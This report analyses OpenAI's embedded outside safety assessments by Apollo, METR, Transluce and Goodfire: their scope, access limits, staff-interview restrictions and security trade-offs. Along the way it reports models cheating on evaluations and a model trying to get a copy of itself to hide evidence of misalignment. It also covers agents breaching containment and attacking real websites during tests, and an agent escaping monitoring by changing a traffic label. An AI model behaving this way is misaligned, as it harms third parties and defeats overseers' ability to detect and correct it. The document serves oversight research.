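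Some harms could get little attention under any of these plans. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A parent couldn't use tests of uplift in biology and cyberattack to judge whether a chatbot is safe for a child. An assessor chosen for expertise in scheming probably isn't the right person to judge that either, and asking the same small team to cover everything would make its work on scheming worse. Still, customers could easily take "assessed by independent experts" to mean that somebody had checked for these other harms.

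### Dividing the work among several assessors

OpenAI expects several assessors to examine different parts of the safety cases, according to their expertise. This makes sense because someone who can design a biology trial may know little about network security, and few organisations could do both well. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also asks companies to use several organisations with different specialities and points of view.

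Every assessor could do good work and still miss a problem that shows only when their findings are combined. Before the Hugging Face breach, a specialist in training could have found the agents' messages in May's rollouts. A security specialist could have investigated the intrusion in July and confirmed that OpenAI had rebuilt the affected service with tighter limits. Neither finding alone would have revealed the remaining problem, that the tests were about to resume with a model trained while the old message board existed.

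Confidence in separate parts doesn't carry over to the whole, either. Suppose a safety case depends on four claims, and four assessors are each 95 per cent confident in one of them. The chance that all four claims are true is at least

1 − (4 × 0.05) = 0.80

Confidence in the overall conclusion could be as low as 80 per cent even if every assessor has judged their own claim correctly. Someone has to decide whether that is good enough for the activity, and check that the four claims together justify the conclusion.

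Some deliberate overlap would help. If two assessors search the same rollouts independently, their results can indicate how much both have missed. Say one finds 20 cases of misbehaviour, the other finds 15, and 10 cases appear on both lists. The second assessor has found half of the first one's cases, which suggests that she finds about half of all cases. Her 15 therefore point to a total of about 30:

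(20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they have found 25 different cases, so about five probably remain. This estimate is too low if some cases are hard for everyone to spot, because both assessors will tend to miss the same ones. The assessors couldn't make the estimate at all if OpenAI gave each of them a different half of the run.

OpenAI's first phase is narrower than the programme Ahmad described. The company says, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access". Apollo and METR will both look for misaligned behaviour connected with training, so their work could overlap usefully if OpenAI gives them records from the same run and lets them compare findings.

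## The four assessors chosen in November 2026 and their tasks

Apollo will study training for evidence for or against four claims about subversion, while METR will examine one very large training run for anything that went wrong. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to measure alignment, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers study what happens inside a model as it trains.

None of the four appears to have published findings by 5 December 2026. By then Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much Apollo would get to assess.

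### Apollo Research

Apollo Research wants to know whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods used to align and control them, and whether the company would notice. Apollo planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. The work has two stages, and Apollo will publish two reports. One will cover whether training rewarded subversion. The other will cover test results, the use of models inside the company, and whether anyone could detect subversive reasoning. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

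Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's list of what it would provide for the first stage:

- selected models and checkpoints, both released and unreleased
- relevant training data and test results
- records of interventions in training
- monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged
- computing power and tools for Apollo's own tests
- researchers who could explain the material, although Apollo may not talk freely to other staff.

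The records of interventions may be the most useful item, because they could help Apollo tell whether staff had removed the cause of an alarming behaviour or only trained away its signs.

Apollo also already has methods from its joint studies of o3 with OpenAI. It could repeat those experiments on current checkpoints to find out whether the same changes still happen during training.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, the plan was in difficulty. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke had mischaracterised the "initial access" OpenAI intended to give and that discussions were continuing. Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standard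 for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

Meinke's description is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's November list, in which the company promised models and checkpoints in the plural. The word "selected" lets OpenAI choose how many, and "initial" suggests that it may add more later. But Apollo has only four months, so late access is much less useful.

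If Meinke is right, Apollo could still refute the claim that training did not reward subversion, because one clear example would be enough. But it could not support that claim for the rest of the model's training, let alone for other models. It could also say almost nothing about whether models attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. In a memo that Faisal quotes, the Nightingale researchers similarly call the access insufficient for the claims Apollo is supposed to assess.

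### METR

METR's task is to find misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026, it concentrated instead on what the model could do, because it thought limited ability was still the main protection against a catastrophic loss of control.

Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with even that measurement. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. It estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted the cheating attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

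OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that ordinary pre-release tests could not rule out that further training was just making models better at evading the monitors, because ruling that out takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

The November agreement gives METR some of that access. It can sample checkpoints from the run, rollouts from training and evaluation, and the records of the monitors that watched for misalignment. Within the limits that it and OpenAI agree on, METR decides what to look for and can change its mind as it learns more. An investigation might go like this:

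1. A researcher reads a rollout in which an agent edits a log it was supposed to leave alone.
2. METR builds a classifier for similar edits and runs it over many more rollouts.
3. It checks which of the confirmed cases OpenAI's monitors had flagged.
4. It puts earlier and later checkpoints in the same situation, to find out when the behaviour began and what brings it out.

The comparison with the monitors' records would be valuable because it would use real misbehaviour instead of staged cases. If METR found 50 serious cases and the monitors had flagged 35 of them, the monitors would have caught 70 per cent. METR would have to find its cases independently. If it started from the monitors' alerts, it would mostly find cases the monitors had caught, which would make the monitors look more effective than they were.

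A single training run provides limited evidence about a company. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach developed over several training runs and a series of cybersecurity tests, so an assessor limited to the largest run might have seen only part of it. If the run is still going, METR may find a problem in time for OpenAI to stop it. Even after the run has finished, METR can influence how OpenAI uses the resulting model and trains the next one.

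OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second look at the company's monitoring.

### Transluce

Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests more than its models. Some of its staff are due to work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, reviewing the alignment tests OpenAI uses in post-training (the training on examples and the reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). They want to know how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

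Transluce expects to see selected tests that OpenAI has not published, safety case documentation and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It will also have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning. It can run some of its own tests on these models and compare the results with OpenAI's.

A test can mislead OpenAI because the grader makes mistakes. In this invented example, OpenAI runs a test of deception 10,000 times and an automatic grader marks 300 answers as deceptive, a rate of 3 per cent. Transluce reads all 300 and agrees about 240 of them. It then reads a random 1,000 of the other 9,700 and finds 20 deceptive answers that the grader passed. Since 2 per cent of 9,700 is 194, the best estimate of the total is

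240 + 194 = 434

The model was therefore deceptive in about 4.3 per cent of cases, and the grader caught only 55 per cent of them. Most of the missed cases are estimated from a small sample, so the true total could easily be 360 or 540. With either total, the reported rate of 3 per cent would be too low.

Rereading the answers to a test can't reveal behavior that the test doesn't cover. For example, a test made up entirely of short conversations might not show how a model behaves after working alone for ten hours. The transcripts from training could help Transluce find such gaps. If it finds a kind of deception in them that none of OpenAI's tests cover, the tests are incomplete, even if each one is accurate.

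On 3 December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described three ways the company measures alignment: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing (deliberately trying to expose misalignment). Transluce's review seems to cover mainly the fixed tests, so even a very favourable report would provide little evidence about the quality of the monitoring or auditing.

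The public will get a report redacted by OpenAI, while the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. The review will last six weeks from early December, including Christmas, which is short for a review of this kind. Transluce calls the review a first step, and both sides intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

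### Goodfire

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. It will send researchers to OpenAI and use its own software to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment.

Goodfire's work could provide evidence that the other assessors lack. Apollo and METR will depend heavily on models' written reasoning, and Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that such reasoning can omit a model's awareness of the grader. If Goodfire found signs of this awareness in a model's internal activity early in a training run, OpenAI staff could look for the tasks producing it before further training strengthened it.

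OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying Goodfire.

### Verdicts and technical help

OpenAI calls all four organisations embedded assessors, but an assessment should have some possible result that counts against the company, and someone outside its management should hear of that result if it occurs. Technical help doesn't need to meet either condition, because an engineer who finds and repairs a fault has done useful work even if no one else learns of it.

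Apollo's project is the clearest case of assessment. It tests stated claims, any of which could be false, and Apollo plans to publish its conclusions. If Apollo declined to reach a conclusion and explained that OpenAI had withheld what Apollo needed, that could also count against OpenAI.

METR's project is also an assessment, though it has no obvious pass mark. If METR found ten serious failures that OpenAI's monitors had missed, that would count against the monitors. METR would have to judge for itself whether the run was also unsafe, based on what the agents had done and how many rollouts it had searched.

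Transluce can also reach a verdict, but on OpenAI's measurements rather than its models. If it finds the tests poor, OpenAI would have weak grounds for saying its models are well behaved, though they still could be. A model could also fail tests that Transluce considers good. Readers could easily mistake a headline such as "Outside experts approve OpenAI's alignment tests" for approval of the models.

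Goodfire's project is mostly technical help. Goodfire could find and publish something damaging, but OpenAI has not asked it to decide whether any particular claim is true. The project doesn't fit well into any of the kinds of outside work that OpenAI described in 2025. Of those kinds, Apollo's and METR's projects are closest to independent evaluation, and Transluce's is closest to a review of methods.

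Better tools for debugging a training run may reduce risk more than another report would. But if staff kept adjusting the training until a worrying internal signal disappeared, that signal could become less reliable as evidence, as written reasoning did after Google's accidental penalty. An assessor who later relied on the signal would need to know whether OpenAI had trained against it.

### What the four projects leave out

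The table compares the November projects with the work that OpenAI asked for in September.

| Work OpenAI asked for in September | Who is doing it in the first phase |
|---|---|
| Find out whether training rewards deception, reward hacking or getting round restrictions | Apollo, for subversion; METR, within one run |
| Judge whether the evidence in safety cases is sound | Apollo, for its four claims; Transluce, for alignment tests |
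| Check whether teams followed the conditions of a safety case | Nobody |
| Test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and prevent uplift in cyberattack and biology | Nobody |
| Test agents against access controls, sandboxes and detection under realistic conditions | Nobody for access controls and sandboxes; Apollo and METR may cover part of detection |

The first phase therefore covers alignment fairly thoroughly but containment hardly at all. OpenAI also hasn't asked any of the four assessors to judge a complete safety case. Transluce may read the documentation, but its task is to review the tests.

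Jailbreaks and uplift are the less worrying omission, because outside organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute already test for both under other arrangements. An embedded assessor might do this testing better.

The lack of work on containment is harder to defend. None of the four tasks is to try to escape a sandbox or trigger an automatic shutdown to see if it works, even though containment failed in both the July breach and the September incident. An assessor can test either safeguard without a theory of the model's goals.

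Of the three areas GovAI recommended starting with, OpenAI's first phase covers alignment and will probably cover some of the monitoring of internal agents. It leaves out the security controls and permissions for those agents.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to start with alignment rather than sandbox security. Attacking a sandbox is risky, as the configuration errors by outside testing companies showed, and a report on its weak points would help a thief. These assessors also have the most experience with alignment. According to NPR, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

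But the omission limits how much reassurance the other projects can give. If Apollo finds no subversion in the records it sees, and METR finds little misbehaviour in the largest run, OpenAI will have some evidence that its models rarely try to escape, but no outside evidence about what would happen if one did. This gap matters more while it remains uncertain how often the models would try.

Nobody is checking compliance with safety cases either, although this might be the easiest gap to close. One person could probably compare the conditions for a sample of runs with the company's records in a few weeks. The September failure suggests that the check would be worthwhile.

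### Redwood Research

Redwood Research, the other organisation that OpenAI was reported in September to be talking to, is not part of the first phase. OpenAI had promised only talks, so it has broken no agreement. It is unclear whether the talks failed or are still going on.

People from Redwood had already worked at OpenAI twice that summer. One of its contractors took part in the Hugging Face investigation by Wijk and colleagues. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a separate three-week exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked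 the fixes.

Redwood specialises in testing whether safeguards would hold against a hostile model, which is much of what the first phase leaves out. Apollo will mainly examine whether OpenAI's models are hostile. METR gained some experience of attacking safeguards in the summer exercise, but its first assignment is to study how models behaved in training. If OpenAI wants an outsider to test its sandboxes and access controls in a second phase, Redwood would be an obvious candidate.

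## How much access assessors get

Apollo and OpenAI are arguing about access because it limits what an assessor can honestly conclude. An assessor who can only send prompts to a model can report how it replied, but not how OpenAI trained it or whether anyone at the company read the alerts.

Stephen Casper and colleagues made this point in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), before any AI company had embedded assessors. They objected that recent audits had relied mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs to a system and sees only its outputs. They argued that auditors also need white-box access, meaning access to a model's parameters (also called weights) and internal activity, and that they should see the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results. Casper later co-wrote GovAI's paper on embedded assessments, which adds access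 to staff and to the systems the company is running.

### What each kind of access can establish

An assessor with the same access as a customer can show that a model will do a particular thing, such as give a dangerous answer, by getting it to do so once. Anyone with an account can try to reproduce the result. The assessor doesn't need the company's permission or rely on evidence the company selected.

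Establishing that a model won't do something is much harder. Suppose a developer has trained a model to behave badly only when a prompt contains a password of eight random lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion (26⁸) possible passwords, so a tester who tried a million a day would need about 570 years to try them all.

Real failures are usually easier to find than that, but a large set of tests can still miss them. GovAI cites Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking Anthropic model. Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in it, although it had a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's own staff chose those tests, and an outsider with a customer account would probably have done worse.

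When a request fails, a tester with only customer access also can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer.

The UK's AI Security Institute had grey-box access when it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. An assessor with this access knows something about how the safeguards work and can aim at their weak points, so a failed attack is better evidence that they are strong. That evidence applies only to attackers who know about as much as the assessor and spend about as much effort, and only to the safeguards the company told the assessor about.

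Some grey-box arrangements also show the probability that a model gives to each possible next fragment of a word. This can reveal behaviour too rare to see by sampling. Suppose a harmful answer always starts with the same five fragments, and the model gives each a probability of 0.1 once it has written the ones before. The probability of the whole opening is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. A tester with customer access would need about 300,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. A tester with the probabilities can calculate it from a single pass through the model, but only for wordings the tester has thought of.

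An assessor with access to a model's weights and internal activity can briefly retrain it to check for hidden abilities. If the model fails nearly every task of some kind but solves most of them after training on a few examples, it probably already had the ability and wasn't using it. This matters because, as GovAI notes, researchers have shown that models can hide dangerous abilities during tests. An assessor can also look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.8.

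White-box access gives assessors stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability or a tendency, but not proof, because retraining can fail for ordinary technical reasons and nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal activity. Assessors also can't learn from the weights which alerts staff ignored.

To check claims about the company, assessors need access to documents, data, running systems and staff. Training data and rollouts can show what a model was rewarded for, and incident records can show how staff responded to a warning. But documents may be incomplete or out of date, so GovAI recommends checking them against the systems and with the people who run them.

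In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, so it could escape monitoring. According to GovAI, METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An assessor with access only to the model's weights could have missed it.

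Staff can explain things that nobody wrote down. For instance, an Anthropic employee told METR that the company's main defence against reward hacking had been to make training tasks harder to cheat on. An assessor can use that to decide which tasks to test, although it doesn't establish that the defence works.

More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. When people from METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach, they had many transcripts and could ask OpenAI how it had put the data together. GovAI points out that they couldn't prompt the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They could therefore reconstruct much of what the agents had done and why, but couldn't test whether the same model would do it again in a similar situation.

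A company can let assessors send prompts to a checkpoint without letting them see or change anything inside it. An assessor with "access to checkpoints" may therefore have no more than customer access to a series of unfinished models. With that access, an assessor could study how behaviour changed during training, but could not run the experiments with fake documents that Apollo and OpenAI ran on o3, which required retraining the model.

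### From access to assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express how far readers can trust an assessor's conclusion. A list of what the assessor had access to doesn't show that directly.

At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company, and at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes AAL-1 as the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommends it as a baseline. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, whose auditors would see more private information, rely less on what the company says and look at its risks more broadly. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3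 or AAL-4.

The scale helps because two assessors can see the same amount of material and deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose OpenAI selects 50,000 transcripts for one assessor, and a second assessor draws 50,000 from the complete log. Even if both read them equally well, the first has to assume that OpenAI left out nothing important.

Brundage and colleagues include records of how a company allocates its computing power among the things auditors should see. These records would help assessors notice training runs the company hasn't mentioned, which more model access can't do. If a company has 100,000 AI chips and the runs and services it has disclosed use 80,000 of them, the assessor can ask what the other 20,000 are doing.

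By this standard, OpenAI's November agreements seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The assessors get much more private information than outsiders usually had before, but each looks at a small part of the company, and OpenAI selects much of the material. Narrow assessments can still support narrow conclusions well, and it would be unreasonable to expect a first pilot to rule out deception. However, the agreements are narrower than what Altman had promised.

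### Altman's promise and the November agreements

On 12 September, Altman promised outside assessors desks, badges, laptops and employee-level access. The table compares that promise with what OpenAI said ten days later and what it agreed to in November.

| | Altman, 12 September | OpenAI, 22 September | Agreements, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Employee-level access | Enough access to challenge OpenAI's assumptions and judge its safeguards independently | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, according to what each assessment needs |
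| Place and equipment | Desks, badges and laptops | Work in OpenAI's offices possible in the most sensitive cases | A secure area on site; for Transluce, temporary workspace and devices from OpenAI |
| Models | Employee-level | Grey-box access for testing safeguards | Selected checkpoints and models, some of them unreleased |
| Code and data | Employee-level | No specific terms announced | Source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, where the assessment needs them |
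| Staff | Employee-level | No specific terms announced | Approved staff; assessors may ask to speak to others |
| Internal chat | Employee-level | No specific terms announced | No access to Slack, according to Von Arx in NPR |

The November column is far more detailed than anything OpenAI published in September. Some of the access it lists is generous, since few outsiders have ever seen an AI company's source code or training data. But the list covers the whole programme, and any one assessor may not get everything on it. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

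Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme and also say clearly that it breaks Altman's promise. He calls the assessors credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. He thinks this looks like a retreat from that stronger commitment, though he hopes the pilot will be a step towards it.

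Tomek Korbak was harsher. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach before the company dismissed him. He wrote on X that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get employee-level access instead of being "hired to do a specific job". He also called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. NPR quotes both remarks. Korbak has a grievance against the company, but he also knows from experience what outside investigators had to ask for.

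Lama Ahmad answered on X that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for testing important safety claims. This doesn't contradict the critics, who were mostly complaining that the access is narrow. An assessor may see an unreleased model that most employees can't use and still be unable to follow a lead to another team.

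Altman's phrase was also vague, because employees don't all have the same access. Someone in OpenAI's sales department, for example, presumably can't read its training data. GovAI offers a more useful comparison, proposing that an assessor have the same access as an employee who does similar risk assessments, or as a senior alignment researcher. The company should also grant requests for more access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the assessor that reason.

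Under the November agreements, by contrast, Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A delay could matter as much as a refusal. If OpenAI took two weeks to approve a request made on the first day, a third of the pilot would be over before Transluce could use the access.

Apollo Research accepted less access than it had called for. In September, it argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. In November, it announced work under "scoped rules of access" and called it a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. There is a reasonable case for accepting these terms, since Apollo will learn more inside OpenAI than outside it and can say publicly what it wasn't allowed to see. The risk is that other companies will offer the same limited access and call it embedded evaluation.

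### Talking to staff

Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. Apollo, one of the two, may talk freely to people on a list OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". A list of approved interviewees is likely to work well for questions the assessor already has. For example, OpenAI can include the engineers who built a monitor so that they can explain what it covers. The list works less well for problems the assessor has never heard of, since the people who know about them may not be on it.

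In this invented example, 400 people work on training, testing and monitoring, and OpenAI approves 20 of them. Five of the 400 know about a serious problem. If the approved staff were a random selection, the chance that none of the five was among them would be about

(1 − 20/400)⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77 per cent. OpenAI would of course choose people for their relevance, which should improve the odds when the problem lies in an area somebody has already thought of. The agents' message board is a less encouraging case. If OpenAI had drawn up a list in May 2026, it might easily have left out the team that had noticed the board.

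OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list. This helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing, because the company must hear of the approach before the conversation can proceed. Some employees will reasonably decide not to raise concerns, particularly after the dismissals around the beginning of October. OpenAI also has a procedure for confirming what assessors learn informally, but it governs what they can publish after an employee has already spoken to them.

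Von Arx was equally critical of assessors' lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She asked readers to imagine being an "employee" who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

An assessor could learn things from old messages that they couldn't learn from interviews. For instance, on-call staff saw no need to stop the agents after the alert of 27 June. Someone interviewed months later would know how badly that turned out, and might remember having had more doubts than they did. If staff discussed the alert on Slack, their messages would show what they knew and worried about at the time, and whether anyone disagreed.

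### Is there really no standard?

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. She said the company expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors and to share what it learned so that others could develop good practice.

The industry hasn't agreed on a standard for assessors' access, and there is little experience to base one on. GovAI knew of no trial of an embedded assessment that covered the security controls and permissions of a company's agents. A company that gave every assessor full access at once might waste much of their time, because people need weeks to learn how such large systems work.

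There was no agreed standard for assessors' access, so OpenAI had to make its own choices, but it had earlier work to draw on. GovAI had published detailed proposals two months earlier, and the AI Evaluator Forum had set out minimum conditions in an open letter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, backed the letter, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The forum also publishes a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. Bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors and food inspectors have worked on other people's premises for decades. The lack of an agreed standard therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI chose to leave out Slack.

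There will soon be some evidence about whether assessors get deeper access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to base their fuller assessment in early 2027 on broader access. Transluce has said it will publish which requests for extra access OpenAI approved and which it declined. If OpenAI approves most requests within days, the complaint about narrow scope will be much weaker.

### The security cost of access

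Some limits on access would make sense even if OpenAI wanted the most thorough assessment possible. An attacker could get into the company's systems through an assessor's account or laptop. GovAI warns that such an attacker could potentially steal weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. Assessors also learn things that aren't in any document, such as how engineers solve a difficult training problem, and they will still know them when they visit a competitor.

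The extra risk depends on how many people already have access. Suppose 500 employees can see a set of secrets, and each has the same small chance of leaking them in a year. Adding 20 assessors with the same chance would raise the expected number of leaks by 4 per cent. If each assessor were five times as likely to leak as an employee, the increase would be 20 per cent.

It isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth. METR and Apollo have both tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have more chances to carry ideas between the two. But an employee may be able to leave and join a rival directly, while a contract can make an assessor wait. GovAI thinks that with strong enough restrictions, assessors could in some respects be less of a risk than employees.

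Security is also a reason to bring assessors inside. A remote assessor needs credentials that work over the internet and relies on the security of their own organisation's network. On site, the company can supply the computer, control what leaves the building and cut off access quickly. A company that keeps assessors out for security reasons but sends sensitive material to their offices may therefore be taking a greater risk than if it let them in.

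### The incidents at UK AISI and Irregular

Outside testing carries risks besides leaks. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its models' activity spread beyond tests run by outside organisations.

UK AISI began the test on 25 July. It told agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden item. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability, and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but not what they could do on the open internet. UK AISI later identified this omission as a possible cause.

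The institute found 19 events that went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another company:

- In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that the other company's agent had left in public view. It also tried to get round account-recovery procedures and request limits, and registered accounts with outside internet services.
- In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held code for exploiting a known software weakness. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI reported no evidence that any real system had contacted it.

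UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days later.

The case at Irregular did more damage. The testing company's invented target shared its name with a real domain, and one model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for operating it. OpenAI thought the model had mistaken the site for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests and notified those affected. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still going on.

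These were competent organisations, and one was part of a government. Their mistakes show that an outside tester with a powerful model and reduced safeguards can harm people who have no part in the test. OpenAI said it would review how it identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or lower safeguards. It also said it would set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop, and write clearer rules for reporting incidents.

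### Which restrictions the risks justify

The incidents at UK AISI and Irregular justify strict rules for running models in live tests. Before an assessor attacks a sandbox or gives a model hacking tools, OpenAI can reasonably insist on an agreed target, an isolated network and a procedure for stopping the agent, tested by both sides. It could also reasonably require assessors to report incidents within hours, given the six days in July and August. Moving these tests into OpenAI's building wouldn't by itself make them safe, because the Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own test environment.

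But neither incident happened because an assessor read a document or spoke to an employee, so the incidents don't justify keeping assessors away from Slack, incident records or engineers who aren't on a list. OpenAI can defend those restrictions only by citing the risk of leaks.

The risk of leaks justifies some of OpenAI's restrictions on assessors. Other fields let outsiders examine valuable secrets without letting them take copies. GovAI describes how European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank under inspection, with read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts review source code on the owner's secured computers, and somebody logs each inspection. OpenAI's secure area and company devices are similar precautions, and they do little to assessors beyond inconveniencing them.

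Weights can be treated similarly. An assessor who wants to retrain a checkpoint or record its internal activity can run the experiment on OpenAI's computers and take away only the approved results, without receiving a copy of the model. Screening assessors before they start is also easy to defend, but giving OpenAI a say over who examines it makes it harder for them to be independent.

Access to Slack is harder to grant, because a company's messages contain legal advice, personal matters and product plans unrelated to safety, all of which an assessor browsing freely would see. This is a good reason to limit an assessor's access to Slack, but not to refuse it entirely. OpenAI could let METR read the channels where staff discuss the training run METR is studying, and the channels for monitoring and incidents, on a company laptop that logs every search. GovAI lists messaging channels as one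 way assessors could gather information from staff.

The limits on which employees assessors can talk to are the hardest to justify on security grounds. The employee already knows the secret, and a confidentiality agreement can bind the assessor no matter which employee is talking. OpenAI could restrict subjects instead, for example by letting any employee discuss safety, monitoring and incidents with an assessor, but not unrelated product plans. Some secrets would still slip out, since people in conversation don't stick to approved subjects. But OpenAI already accepts that risk with the employees on its list, and those who work most closely on the models probably know the most valuable secrets.

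## Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators

Altman's promise of employee-level access followed a similar one from Anthropic. In an essay published earlier in September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside assessors work inside the company. His first concern, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He called on the industry to slow down.

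The commitment complements the call to slow down, because an assessor inside a company might be able to tell how much of its research its own models are doing and whether it has really slowed down, which people outside can't easily do.

Altman agreed with Amodei about slowing down and made his own promise on 12 September. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused to slow down and called for independent outside assessment instead, according to a 16 September headline that Wallstreetcn lists beside 杨's article. An assessor could do the same work under either policy, but a company that has ruled out slowing down has fewer ways to respond if the assessor finds a serious problem.

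Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded assessor on 18 September, four days before OpenAI announced its plan. By 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic were also discussing testing each other's models for safety risks, according to another headline on the same Wallstreetcn page. Neither appears to have announced an agreement by 5 December.

Mutual testing has some advantages. Each company knows how to train such models, has far more computing power than a nonprofit and would be happy to find a fault its rival had missed. But OpenAI would be least willing to show a rival its training data or the details of an RL run, so the two companies would probably test each other's finished or nearly finished models, much as outside assessors did before September. Each might also soften its criticism if it expected a harsh report in return.

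### What Accenture is to do

Faculty, a London AI firm that Accenture bought in January 2026, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this includes evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment, and testing their safeguards. Anthropic expects Accenture to draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge should help with safeguards for customers, but it is less obviously useful for working out what a training run has rewarded, the sort of question Apollo and METR specialise in.

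Anthropic says, in broad terms, that embedded assessors would have access comparable to an employee's. This would let them observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, look for blind spots and report incidents.

On paper, this is much more generous than OpenAI's November terms, which include a list of approved staff. But Anthropic was describing embedded assessors in general. Accenture could do all the work on its own list with a finished model and a description of the safeguards, and Anthropic did not say whether Accenture would see rollouts, training data or incident records. Anthropic wrote that many details were unsettled and that no standards existed for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report it.

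### The billion dollars

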